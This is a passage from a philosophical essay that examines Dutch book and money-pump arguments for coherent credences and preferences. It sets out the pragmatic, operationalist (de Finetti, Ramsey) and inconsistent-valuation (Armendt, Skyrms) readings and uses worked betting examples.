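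This removes the condition that the agent must expect to be exploited, and it changes which objections are relevant. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may have good effects. Halstead (2015), in *The Impotence of the Value Pump*, argues that losing out in a pump is no reason to think someone irrational. Gustafsson answers that he never inferred irrationality from bad results. He condemns paying for something the agent could have kept for free, when she knew every offer in advance. He isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to be costly. He grants that accepting the first trade can be rational given her preferences, and blames the structure of those preferences.

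This argument departs from the pragmatic reading. Gustafsson considers a candidate who never meets the dean, and so never loses anything, just as irrational as one who does, so exposure to loss can't be what is wrong with him. But the argument still has a practical premise, because it starts from what would be irrational to do. It also still requires that the agent care about something she could pay with, though anyone with a cycle of preferences cares about something. The principle covers only combinations of preferences, so it doesn't by itself apply to incoherent credences. Schwarz's argument in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* is one way of extending the idea to them, by imagining a counterpart who has the same credences and cares only about the payoff of each bet.

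Whether to accept Gustafsson's principle depends on what we think makes preferences rational. Someone might hold that preferences are rational if they serve a person well in the circumstances that person is likely to meet. On this view, nothing is wrong with cyclic preferences where no one is likely to exploit them. Gustafsson's principle rules this view out, but the claim that there is no rational luck comes close to denying the view, so it won't persuade someone who holds it.

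### Three agents

The three agents below each lack some part of the condition on which the loss would give them a reason to be coherent.

Vineberg mentions that there could be a prize for incoherence. Suppose an eccentric gives an agent $1,000 for having credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and a bookie then takes $0.20 from her. She ends up $999.80 ahead. If the loss was the only thing wrong with her credences, the prize has more than made up for it and she has nothing left to correct.

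Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, replies that a norm can be outweighed without being refuted. Rich rewards may make inconsistency worth having, but they only show that "rational choice might sometimes yield irrational belief." He adds that the flaw lies in the agent's judgments and that she needn't be crazy or blameworthy for having it. This is plausible, but a defender of the pragmatic reading can't simply borrow it. Armendt says that his norm, which forbids valuing the same option in two ways at once, doesn't depend on the advice to promote one's goals, so the agent's judgments are still flawed after she gets the prize. On the pragmatic reading, the $0.20 and the $1,000 are amounts on one scale, and the $0.20 is just the cost of getting the $1,000.

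Gustafsson could agree with Armendt about an agent who is paid to have cyclic preferences. The agent's preferences would still be irrational, because in some possible situation they would force her to pay for nothing, but they would also be well worth having.

For an agent who will never trade, it makes no difference whether losses can be in free time or committee work as well as money. Ramsey would say that she bets that a train will run whenever she leaves for the station, so to be safe from loss she would have to avoid every choice under uncertainty, not just every bookie. But if she does avoid all such choices, perhaps because someone else makes her decisions, then on the pragmatic reading she has no reason to be coherent.

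It would be odd to conclude that she has no credences or preferences to criticize. As *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* points out, someone who prefers one option to another will typically hope for it and fear getting the other, and not just be willing to pay for it. An agent who never trades could still hope for A rather than B, for B rather than C and for C rather than A. If that is a defect, a loss can at most be a sign of it. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen goes further and imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. He thinks that if any of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", there would surely be something wrong with their beliefs. Such agents have no ends, so a reason to avoid loss would not apply to them, whatever currency the loss is measured in.

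An agent who doesn't care about money has no reason to regret losing $0.20. She also has no reason to price the rain ticket at $0.60, so the premise connecting her credences to her betting quotients fails, as does the premise that the loss is bad. Both premises are restored if the bets are in hours off, which she does value. The reply was designed for this case, and it shows that the argument never depended on using dollars. But if no one will ever offer her anything but money, she has no practical reason to change her credences. Anyone who still calls them irrational, because she would lose if offered bets in hours, is relying on a merely possible loss, as Gustafsson does.

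### The wrong kind of reason for a belief

Even an agent who wants money and expects to meet a bookie might deny that the loss counts against her beliefs. If someone offers her $1,000 to believe that it will rain, she has a reason to want the belief and perhaps to take a pill that produces it, but the offer is not evidence that it will rain. Joyce calls such reasons prudential because they concern how holding an opinion affects a person's happiness. Epistemic reasons concern how accurately the opinion represents the world.

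The threat of losing $0.20 is also a prudential reason to be coherent. Kennedy and Chihara, whom Joyce quotes, objected that the prospect of losing money "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs." Christensen adds that even if incoherent people did suffer practical difficulties, it wouldn't obviously follow that their beliefs were epistemically defective. This objection is separate from the hypothetical-imperative charge, because it would still apply if everyone wanted money and a bookie stood on every corner. Everyone would then have a reason to be coherent, but the reason would be prudential rather than epistemic.

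A thoroughgoing pragmatist could deny that beliefs have any merits beyond their usefulness. Joyce regards this as a refusal to do epistemology, since we can plainly ask whether someone's beliefs agree with the facts as well as whether they serve her. He has more sympathy for the suggestion that a tendency to throw money away is a symptom of epistemic faults, since people who choose poor means to their ends have often weighed their evidence badly or indulged in wishful thinking. On this suggestion, though, the loss is only evidence of a fault. The fault it reveals may also not be epistemic. Joyce thinks that a Dutch book ultimately reveals inconsistent preferences, and he can't see why that should count as an epistemic defect. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises the same worry about both Dutch book arguments and representation theorems, because they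 connect beliefs to preferences, which are "not clearly within the epistemic domain."

This objection is weaker against money-pump arguments, because preferences are already practical attitudes. But a similar distinction applies to preferences. If the dean paid the candidate to prefer the assistant professorship, the payment would be a reason to want the preference, but it wouldn't make the job more attractive.

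Joyce's own solution replaces the loss of money with a loss of accuracy. He starts from a game in which the miser receives a dollar, announces a number for each of several propositions and then pays a penalty. Under one scoring rule, the penalty is the average squared distance between her numbers and the truth values, which are 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If she announces 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and it rains, the squared distances are 0.16 and 0.36, so she pays 26 cents. She pays the same if it doesn't rain. If she had announced 0.5 for each, she would have paid 25 cents either way.

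So far this is another sure loss, and a miser has only a prudential reason to avoid it. But Joyce argues that we can treat the penalty as a measure of how far her credences are from the truth. He proves that, given certain conditions on how to measure accuracy, for every set of credences that violates the axioms, some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out.

A reader might object that this is another hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who want accurate beliefs. Joyce lists several accounts of why believers should aim at the truth. Some philosophers consider it an intellectual obligation. Others think a state isn't a belief unless the person who has it counts it as a success only if it is true. On the second account, an agent can't avoid the imperative by not aiming at the truth, because then she wouldn't have beliefs.

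## The operationalist reading: coherence as a condition for measuring belief

On the operationalist reading, an agent's credences are whatever a certain betting procedure measures, and the procedure gives usable results only if her answers obey the probability axioms. On this view, she can't have credences and opt out of coherence, much as nobody can have beliefs and opt out of aiming at the truth if a state must have that aim to be a belief.

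Operationalism is the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity defines the quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave it its best-known statement in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), arguing that the concept of length is nothing more than the operations we use to determine lengths. De Finetti thought about probability in the same way. In a passage that Christensen quotes in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, he says that defining probability by betting preferences gives it a meaning, and that without such a definition it would have "remained at the level of verbal diarrhoea."

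Schwarz explains the idea in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* by comparing credence with mass. A chunk of iron has no numbers written in it, but we can stipulate that it has a mass of 2 kg if it balances two copies of a standard kilogram. In the betting version, the $1 prize serves as the standard kilogram, and we adjust the price of the ticket until the agent is as willing to buy it as to sell it. If a credence were instead the intensity of a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to see why anyone ought to feel maximal conviction about every tautology, or why a feeling should guide choices in proportion to its strength.

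### De Finetti's procedure

The agent names a price, as a fraction of the prize, and an opponent chooses the stake and the direction of the trade. These rules are much the same as in Jackson and Pargetter's forced betting, but here the set-up is used to measure her credence rather than to threaten her, and her credence is defined as the price she named.

The opponent chooses the direction of the trade so that the agent has a reason to name the price she considers fair, just as a child has a reason to cut a cake evenly when another child picks the first slice. Suppose the agent would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket on rain at $0.60. If she names $0.70, the opponent can sell her the ticket for ten cents more than she thinks it is worth, and if she names $0.50, he can buy it from her for ten cents less.

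This works less well if she knows something about the opponent. If she is sure that he considers rain 90% likely, she can name $0.85 and expect him to buy. She then receives $0.85 for a ticket she would have sold for $0.60, and her price is better evidence of her opinion of him than of her opinion of the weather.

We can use the sure loss to check whether a set of prices counts as a measurement. Buying a ticket on no rain for $0.60 has the same results as selling a ticket on rain for $0.40, since in both cases the agent gains $0.40 if it stays dry and loses $0.60 if it rains. So the agent in the rain example, who names $0.60 for each ticket, has in effect named two prices for the ticket on rain. We get 0.6 as the degree of belief in rain if we ask about rain, but 0.4 if we ask about no rain and subtract the answer from 1. The prices therefore fail to measure the agent's belief, just as a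 balance that gave a piece of iron one mass in the left pan and another in the right would fail to measure its mass.

The Dutch book theorem and its converse show that a set of betting prices exposes an agent to a sure loss exactly when the prices violate the probability axioms. De Finetti could therefore use the possibility of a sure loss to test for conflicting readings, and he called prices that fail the test incoherent. The test doesn't depend on whether the agent ever meets a bookie or cares about losing $0.20, just as an object's mass doesn't depend on whether anyone ever weighs it.

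The definition also answers Kennedy and Chihara's objection that an agent could announce coherent prices while keeping incoherent credences. If her credences are the prices she names, they cannot be incoherent when the prices are coherent.

### Ramsey's measurement by preference

Ramsey considered the betting method fundamentally sound but too narrow and inexact. Money is one source of error. Schwarz describes someone who has £1.50 but needs £1.70 for the bus, and will otherwise walk home in the rain. He might sensibly pay all he has for a bet that pays £1.70 if a coin lands heads. His betting quotient is about 0.88, though he knows the coin is fair. Ramsey also said that some people enjoy or dislike gambling, and that offering someone a bet may change the opinion we are trying to measure, as inserting an electric charge can disturb the field it was meant to detect.

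His own method starts from a psychological assumption, that people act as if they were maximizing expected value. If some good depends on a proposition the agent is unsure of, she multiplies its value by a fraction, and that fraction is her degree of belief. To find the fraction, Ramsey needed only her preferences among gambles, whose prizes could be anything she cared about. The construction has three steps:

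1. Find a proposition with credence one half. It has to be ethically neutral, which means that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it is true. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book and doesn't care how a certain coin lands. We offer her either the holiday on heads and the book on tails, or the book on heads and the holiday on tails. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, her credence in heads is 0.5, because if she were more confident of heads she would want the holiday on heads.
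2. Build a scale of value. We assign 0 to the book and 100 to the holiday, which is as arbitrary as the zero and the unit of the Celsius scale. If she is indifferent between a concert for certain and a toss of the coin for the holiday or the book, the concert is worth 50. A toss between the concert and the holiday locates 75, and further tosses fill in the scale.
3. Measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between a dinner worth 60 and a gamble that gives her the holiday if it rains and the book if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is then 60/100, or 0.6. In general, if she is indifferent between an outcome worth *a* for certain and a gamble worth *b* if a proposition is true and *c* if it is false, her credence in the proposition is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

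The third step works only if the fraction is the same whichever outcomes we use. Suppose the agent in the rain example also values at 60 a gamble that gives her the holiday if it stays dry and the book if it rains. Then *a* is 60, *b* is 0 and *c* is 100, and the formula gives a credence of 0.4 in rain, where the first gamble gave 0.6. By Ramsey's definition, she doesn't have a credence in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* states that the definition presupposes that an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

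The method no longer depends on how she values money, but it does depend on ethically neutral propositions, a notion philosophers have questioned. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott constructs a measurement that doesn't need such propositions.

### Representation theorems as a replacement for the Dutch book

The three steps are a way to find an agent's credences and utilities, if she has any. A representation theorem states conditions on her preferences that guarantee that she does. The theorem behind expected utility theory in Gustafsson's form takes the probabilities as given and yields only the utilities. Ramsey sketched a theorem that yields both, and Savage later proved one. Such a theorem shows that if her preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, there is a coherent set of credences and a utility scale such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected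 utility. The credences are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Christensen points out in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that a theorem is not yet an argument, and lays out the argument in three premises:

- Preference consistency: an ideally rational agent's preferences obey the axioms.
- The representation theorem: preferences that obey the axioms can be represented by a unique coherent set of credences together with utilities.
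- Representation accuracy: if an agent's preferences can be represented in this way, the credences and utilities in the representation are the ones she really has.

It follows that an ideally rational agent has coherent credences. Nobody loses money at any point.

Patrick Maher, a philosopher of science, thinks this argument should replace the Dutch book argument. He describes probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences." On his account, an interpretation is correct if it makes good enough sense of the person's preferences and better sense than any rival. It is perfect if all her preferences maximize expected utility under it. Maher also criticizes the package principle, which the representation theorem doesn't require because it doesn't involve adding up bets that the agent accepted separately. Hájek gives another reason to prefer the theorem.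 If a Dutch book argument measures its stakes in utility, the representation theorem behind the utility scale already provides an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book may be superfluous.

However, the strength of the argument depends on how plausible its axioms are. Hájek finds transitivity a much more plausible requirement of consistency than continuity, which theorists adopt mainly to represent utilities by real numbers.

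The credences are also unique only if we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility in the standard sense. Lyle Zynda, as Christensen reports, showed that incoherent credences and a different rule of choice can produce the same preferences. Suppose, for example, that we replace every credence by its square and have the agent weight each outcome by the square root of her credence. Someone we had described as having credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain now has 0.25 in each, but she makes the same choices. Zynda concludes that we can still choose the coherent description, but on practical grounds. That weakens the claim that we can use the theorem to discover what she believes.

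### An idle norm or a missing one

An operationalist has to say whether incoherent prices measure anything. If they don't, the agent in the rain example has no credence in rain, and nobody can have incoherent credences. "Credences ought to be coherent" is then like "a kilogram ought to weigh as much as another kilogram". Nobody can violate it, so it can't guide anyone or show that anyone has made a mistake.

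If incoherent prices do measure something, she has credences of 0.6 and 0.6. This follows naturally from defining each credence by the price of a single ticket, and it fits de Finetti's practice of calling some degrees of belief incoherent. But the definition now determines only what her credences are. By the Dutch book theorem, someone could build a losing set of bets from them, and we still need a reason to think that this is a fault. An operationalist who gives the loss as the reason has adopted the pragmatic reading.

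An operationalist might accept that nobody has incoherent credences and restate the norm as "arrange your prices so that they measure something". An agent can easily violate this norm. A psychologist who wants to describe her with a single number has a reason to want her to obey it, but the agent herself has a reason to obey it only if conflicting prices are bad for her or irrational in themselves. The operationalist's definition of credence supports neither claim.

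Another response is to deny that coherence is primarily a demand on people. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading with one on which subjective probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. On this view, a theorist who describes someone as an expected-utility maximizer has to assume the axioms. This position is coherent, but it leaves open whether people ought to fit the description.

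Some of the axioms look more like conventions than demands. Schwarz asks why it would be irrational to believe something to degree 7, and suggests that we have merely decided to represent certainty by 1. Additivity isn't a convention of this kind. If someone names $0.60 for each of the two rain tickets, no change of units would make her prices agree, so she hasn't just chosen an unusual scale.

### Credence without betting

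In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen argues that the definition is mistaken in any case. He notes that the probability axioms are interesting as norms only if people can break them. It must be possible, for instance, to be very confident that it will rain but less confident that it will rain or snow. Confidence in rain normally leads to at least as much confidence in "rain or snow", just as it normally leads to a willingness to pay for a ticket on rain. Christensen sees no reason to regard the link to preferences as more essential than the link to other beliefs, so if someone can be confident of rain when the link to her other beliefs has failed, he thinks she can also be confident of it when the link to her preferences has failed.

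An operationalist could answer that preferences are easier to observe than other beliefs, but that shows only that preferences are a convenient way to measure belief, not that belief consists in them. It is better to drop operationalism and appeal to the role of credences in explaining behavior. For example, we explain why someone sold a stock by saying that he became more confident it would fall. Perhaps a credence just is the state that combines with utilities to produce such choices, which would make its link to preference part of its nature.

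In his later paper, Christensen replies to this answer that credences explain much more than choices. An athlete performs badly because he is not confident of success. A man alone in his house grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in it. Patients improve because they are confident they have taken an effective drug. If all these effects help to define a credence, the interpretation that best fits someone's preferences may not be the best one overall, and representation accuracy can fail.

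Ramsey tried to limit the claim to belief as a basis of action. Christensen objects that a single state disposes people both to bet that there is an intruder and to fear him. A definition that mentions only betting makes it mysterious why these dispositions go together.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek push the separation further with the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but no bet interests him, because he doesn't care about winning or losing. If his credences were betting prices, he wouldn't have any. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept, which our theories of belief and decision help us understand without defining it in other terms.

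One could say that the monk is still disposed to bet in the right way if he ever starts to care about something. Christensen replies that the monk may be incapable of caring, or that whatever made him care might also change his beliefs. A more promising defense defines a credence by its typical effects. The monk's state counts as high confidence because in most people such a state supports a high price. This lets the monk keep his credences. But it also allows an unusual person's prices to differ from her credences, so we can no longer infer from a Dutch book against her that her credences are incoherent.

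We can still use bets to measure belief. Christensen accepts that preferences can be very reliable evidence of credences, as a thermometer is of temperature. He also thinks that the representation theorem argument can replace the definition of credences in terms of preferences with a norm he calls Informed Preference: an ideally rational agent prefers a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A if and only if she is more confident of B than of A. The argument then applies to ideally rational agents, whose coherence was in question anyway. Like his revised Dutch book argument, it has to assume a norm about how beliefs and preferences should fit together.

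### When the prices mismeasure belief

Betting prices can mislead even as evidence of belief. Schwarz is quite confident that he won't buy any bets today, but he wouldn't pay even £0.10 for a ticket that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying the ticket would make him lose. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* treats such cases as a fundamental difficulty. A price reflects how confident the agent is that a proposition would be true if she had the opportunity to bet on it and did so, which can differ from how confident she is that it is true. An operationalist can avoid some of these cases by asking about bets that someone else will place on the agent's behalf. But then he is choosing the procedure because it gives the right answer, which he could not do if the procedure defined the right answer.

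Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane identified a less visible error in "When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief" (1990). They pointed out that the value of the stakes may depend on the event the agent is betting on. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, but a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to her if it rains, because she will need a taxi. If she buys the ticket on rain for $0.60, she gains $0.40 if it rains and loses $0.60 if it doesn't. The gain and the loss matter equally to her, so $0.60 is her fair price. For the same reason, her fair price for the ticket on no rain is $0.40.

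| | Rain | No rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Her fair price for a $1 ticket | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 |

Her prices add up to $1 and no bookie can exploit them, yet both differ from her credences by 0.1. So prices can be coherent without accurately measuring credences. If the bets paid in hours off work, which she values equally in any weather, she would name a price of 0.5 for rain instead of 0.6. An operationalist who takes her credence to be the price she names would have to say that she has one credence in dollars and another in hours.

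De Finetti's procedure also assumes that the agent has a single price. Many people would buy the ticket on rain for $0.50 or less, sell it for $0.70 or more, and prefer not to trade at prices in between. If we force such a person to name one price, she may say $0.60, but we have no reason to think this number describes her opinion better than $0.55.

We could instead record both prices and treat her credence as the range between them. Statisticians such as Peter Walley have developed theories of this kind, but these theories change what the Dutch book argument establishes. Suppose she also buys the ticket on no rain for up to $0.30 and sells it for $0.50 or more. Buying both tickets costs her at most $0.80 and pays $1, and selling both brings in at least $1.20. She avoids a sure loss even though her buying prices add up to less than $1 and her selling prices to more. So if we allow two prices,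 avoiding a Dutch book no longer requires an agent to have a single credence in each proposition, with those credences obeying the axioms.

### Penalties instead of bets

In *Theory of Probability*, published in English in 1974, de Finetti added a second procedure, which he came to prefer because it has no opponent. The agent announces her numbers and incurs the squared-distance penalty that Joyce later reinterpreted as a measure of inaccuracy. Her numbers are incoherent if some other set would have incurred a smaller penalty whatever happened, as with 0.6 and 0.6.

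The penalty gives a coherent agent a reason to announce her credence. If her credence in rain is *p* and she announces *x*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, so she expects to pay least if she sets *x* equal to *p*. With a credence of 0.6, she expects to pay 24 cents if she announces 0.6, 25 cents if she announces 0.5 and 40 cents if she announces 1. Nobody chooses a side of a bet, so she can't gain by guessing which side they will choose.

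Penalties don't solve the other problems, though. The monk doesn't mind paying them. The agent who needs a taxi in the rain minds a penalty more when it rains, and with a credence of 0.5 she would still announce 0.6.

The calculation also depends on the agent's credence in no rain being 1 − *p*. If her credences in rain and no rain are really both 0.6, and she uses both as weights, she minimizes her weighted penalty by announcing 0.5 for each, which is coherent. De Finetti could say that these are therefore her credences, in which case she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks she is still too confident has to explain, without relying on the procedure, what her confidence consists in and what is wrong with it.

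## Inconsistent valuation of the same option

In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey explained what is wrong with someone who is too confident of both rain and no rain. Such a person's decisions would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey called absurd. He added his remark about the cunning bettor only after making this point.

Just before this, in the longer passage that Hájek quotes, Ramsey calls incoherent credences inconsistent because they violate the laws of preference. One such law is that someone who prefers a holiday to a book can't prefer the book for certain to a gamble that gives her the holiday if it rains and the book if it doesn't. Armendt infers that Ramsey meant the Dutch book to illustrate a situation that was already bad, and credits Skyrms with emphasizing this earlier.

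Skyrms sets aside the question of how best to set prices for actual opponents and looks for a deeper inconsistency behind the Dutch book, because he thinks that only this bears on the foundations of probability. He calls the bettor a "dramatic device" that Ramsey used to bring out the inconsistency. The argument then keeps the first two steps of Hájek's original version, which lead from credences to betting quotients and from incoherent quotients to a Dutch book. As Hájek restates it, the last two steps become:

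3. If there is a Dutch book at the agent's quotients, she values the same state of affairs inconsistently, depending on how someone presents it.
4. If she values the same state of affairs inconsistently, she is irrational.

### One option, two prices

Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which is giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. In Skyrms's example, the bookie is the one with the divided mind. He values two contracts on a race at one ounce of gold each, one that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins and one that pays a pound if Molly wins. But he puts a value of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either of them wins.

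| Winner | Both single contracts together | Contract on "Stewball or Molly" |
|---|---|---|
| Stewball | 1 pound | 1 pound |
| Molly | 1 pound | 1 pound |
| Another horse | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bookie's price | 2 ounces | 4 ounces |

A bettor can exploit him in three steps:

1. She notices that the two columns describe one betting arrangement. Skyrms defines a betting arrangement by what it pays in each possible state of affairs, and the payoffs are the same in every row.
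2. She notices that the bookie has two prices for it, two ounces under one description and four under the other.
3. She sells it to him at the higher price and buys it back at the lower one. Whatever she owes him on the contract she sold, he owes her on the two she bought, so she keeps two ounces of gold whichever horse wins.

The last step needs a customer, but the bookie has two prices for one arrangement whether or not anyone notices.

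His price of two ounces for the pair assumes that the pair is worth the sum of its parts. This is a form of the package principle, which some critics reject. Skyrms therefore gives another argument that doesn't add up the prices of separate bets, and we can adapt it to the rain example. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the weather for its own sake. Someone tosses a coin that she knows is fair, and gives her the ticket on rain if it lands heads and the ticket on no rain if it lands tails. She can work out what this gift is worth in two ways:

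- However the coin lands, she will have a ticket that she values at $0.60, so the gift is worth $0.60.
- Whatever the weather, she has an even chance of holding the winning ticket and collecting $1, so the gift is worth $0.50.

She would avoid the conflict if her credences were both 0.5. Skyrms's own version starts from someone who is indifferent between the two tickets and concludes that her credence in each proposition must be one half. He thinks the same method works for any number of equally probable alternatives, and that the rest of the probability calculus is then not difficult to derive. The method's main assumption, which is harder to deny than the package principle, is that an arrangement worth the same amount in every possible case is worth that amount.

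### Why the norm doesn't depend on the agent's goals

Armendt separates the norm against divided-mind inconsistency from the advice to promote one's goals, and describes the norm as one about how we should specify our interests. The coin gift shows why that norm might come before the advice. Suppose someone offers the agent $0.55 for the gift. The advice implies both that she should keep the gift, because it is worth $0.60 to her, and that she should sell it, because it is worth $0.50 to her. She can't use the advice to decide what to do until her valuations agree.

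Armendt therefore has little to say to someone who sees nothing wrong with valuing one thing in two ways. He thinks it would be difficult to find a more fundamental principle for arguing that this is a flaw. But explaining what is wrong with contradictory beliefs poses the same difficulty, and few people take that as a reason to tolerate contradictions.

If the fault lies in the valuations, many of the usual objections lose their force. Critics say that there are no cunning bettors, that bets may never pay off, and that losing money under compulsion is no sign of irrationality. Armendt replies that these objections "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates." The agent values the gift at both $0.60 and $0.50 even if nobody ever offers her $0.55 for it.

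Armendt gives a similar answer to the complaint that placing bets takes time, so the agent might have changed her mind between bets. Suppose we tell a man that his beliefs contradict each other, and he replies that he may have changed his mind while expressing them. He may have, but this is no defense of holding contradictory beliefs at one time. The same goes for credences. For the story about the bookie, Armendt only has to suppose that the agent's credences stay the same while the bookie makes his offers; he isn't trying to prove that they would.

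He admits that betting is an imperfect model of how people choose. For him, the important questions are whether wagers resemble choices under uncertainty closely enough and whether payoffs adequately represent what people care about. He thinks that someone who denies that people have degrees of belief that guide their actions rejects the subject of the argument without finding a fallacy in it.

However, critics also ask why the odds an agent announces should count as her beliefs, and this common objection applies to more than the story about the bookie. Armendt can drop the announcement, but his argument still needs some link between credences and valuations. If the agent's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have no influence on what the tickets are worth to her, she doesn't value the same option in two different ways, and the story doesn't illustrate any inconsistency.

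### Incoherent credences without two prices

Vineberg accepts that agents who violate additivity typically assign two values to the same option, but argues that an agent can be incoherent without doing so. Suppose an agent's only credence is 0.9 in "it will rain or it will not rain". This violates normalization, but she has one price for one ticket, and there seems to be nothing for that price to conflict with.

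Armendt had already suggested an answer in a footnote. A ticket on a tautology pays $1 whatever happens, so it is equivalent to a gift of $1. The agent values the ticket at $0.90 and the gift at $1, so she has two valuations of the same option after all. This seems right, at least if she can see that the ticket is certain to pay. But only the $0.90 valuation comes from a credence. The $1 valuation is just the value of a dollar to her, so her fault isn't a conflict between two degrees of belief.

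Vineberg also points out that an agent could avoid giving different evaluations by having the same confidence in every proposition. If her credence is always 0.4, she will pay $0.40 for a $1 ticket on any proposition, however it is worded. Her credences in heads and tails are also 0.4, so she values the coin gift at $0.40 whether she thinks first about the coin or the weather. But she would still sell, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 whether or not it rains. Unless she would also sell a dollar bill for $0.40, Armendt's comparison applies to her too.

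Armendt's account fits less well when a credence is above 1. Someone with credence 1.2 in rain will pay $1.20 for a ticket that pays at most $1, so she loses $0.20 if it rains and $1.20 if it doesn't. Armendt compares this to paying a fallible arsonist to hurt us instead of paying for insurance. The bettor's obvious mistake is to value the ticket at more than the most it could pay, and she can make it without also valuing the ticket at a second price. Armendt concedes that this case may involve more than a consistency principle. Like Schwarz, he regards the upper limit of 1 as an arbitrary choice of scale.

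### When two descriptions count as one option

Hájek asks whether having two valuations is really inconsistent. We call a golfer consistent if he plays equally well every week, but a golfer who doesn't has broken no law of logic. Having two valuations where there should be one might be inconstancy in this everyday sense. Armendt's charge is more serious because he says both valuations are of the same thing, so the argument depends on what counts as the same thing.

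The difficulty is clearest in Vineberg's example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in the theorem because she hasn't heard that Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. A ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true is as certain to pay as a ticket on "rain or no rain", but she would sell it for $0.90. She can't tell that the ticket is as good as a gift of $1 unless she can prove the theorem or learns that someone has.

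On one view, a proposition is the set of possible circumstances in which it is true, so every necessary truth is the same proposition. An agent who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 but has a credence of 0.9 in another necessary truth then has two different credences in one proposition under different names. On other views, propositions have a finer structure, and she has different credences in different propositions. Vineberg concludes that on at least some ways of understanding propositions, the agent need not be making two judgments about the same one.

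Hájek raises the same question about sentences. Two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, and he wonders whether failing to recognize their equivalence is an inconsistency or just a failure to be logically omniscient. Similarly, a collector who doesn't know that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain might pay $5,000 for a letter by Twain but only $50 for the same letter if the dealer says it is by Clemens. His choice depends on the form of the offer, but it is not absurd.

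Skyrms anticipates part of this problem. He takes Ramsey to require valuations to be extensional, meaning that they do not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use. Beliefs are notoriously not extensional, as the collector shows. Skyrms replies that the two descriptions of a betting arrangement are equivalent by truth-functional logic, the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The collector needed a fact about literary history, but the bookie already has all he needs to see that the two horse-race contracts together pay the same as the contract on "Stewball or Molly".

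This reply doesn't extend to Fermat's Last Theorem, which is not a truth of truth-functional logic. A defender could accept that and demand certainty only about truths of logic. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a test that would help to identify those truths. She counts an agent as incoherent if and only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. "It will rain or it will not rain" is true whatever "rain" means, so an agent who would regard selling a ticket on it for $0.90 as fair fails the test. Fermat's theorem would be false if "plus" meant something suitably different, so it seems an agent could doubt it and still pass.

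However, even elementary logic can be too hard for an agent to follow. A truth table for a tautology built from 100 simple sentences would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than a million trillion trillion. If the agent sells a ticket on that tautology for $0.90, she violates normalization and values the ticket at less than a gift that is no better in any row. Armendt can call this a blameless flaw in her valuations, since he allows for inconsistency in complex situations. But Ramsey's word "absurd" would be a strange description of her choice. It fits the rain example, where she only has to notice that exactly one ticket will win.

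### Sure gains, and the missing converse

Suppose the horse-race bettor gets her trades the wrong way round, buying the contract on "Stewball or Molly" for four ounces and selling the two single contracts for one ounce each. The bookie is then certain to gain two ounces. Hájek points out that a sure gain reveals the same double valuation as a sure loss, so the possibility of a sure gain is a problem for the pragmatic reading but not for the inconsistent-valuation reading.

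This holds only if the agent regards the prices as exactly fair. The coherent agent who bought the ticket on rain for $0.50 and the ticket on no rain for $0.30 was also certain to gain, but only because she paid $0.80 for a pair she valued at $1 under any description.

Hájek also points out that nobody has proved the converse, that coherent agents never value the same option in two different ways. If they sometimes do, avoiding this inconsistency is no reason to be coherent. The converse Dutch book theorem doesn't prove that they never do, because it covers only bets at the agent's betting quotients, and she may value an option in two ways that don't show up in those quotients.

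For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She will pay only $0.50 to be given a dollar now that she must return if it stays dry, because that sounds to her like a loan. Both deals leave her with a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Her credences are coherent, but she puts two prices on the same arrangement.

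So coherent credences don't guarantee consistent valuations. But the argument may not need such a strong converse. In discussing sure losses, Hájek suggests that it may be enough if people who obey a rule can possibly avoid the trouble, provided that everyone who violates it is exposed. We can show this much for double valuation. Suppose a coherent agent values every arrangement at its average payoff. If it pays *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in the different possible states, and her credences in those states are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its value to her is

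*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *cₙxₙ*.

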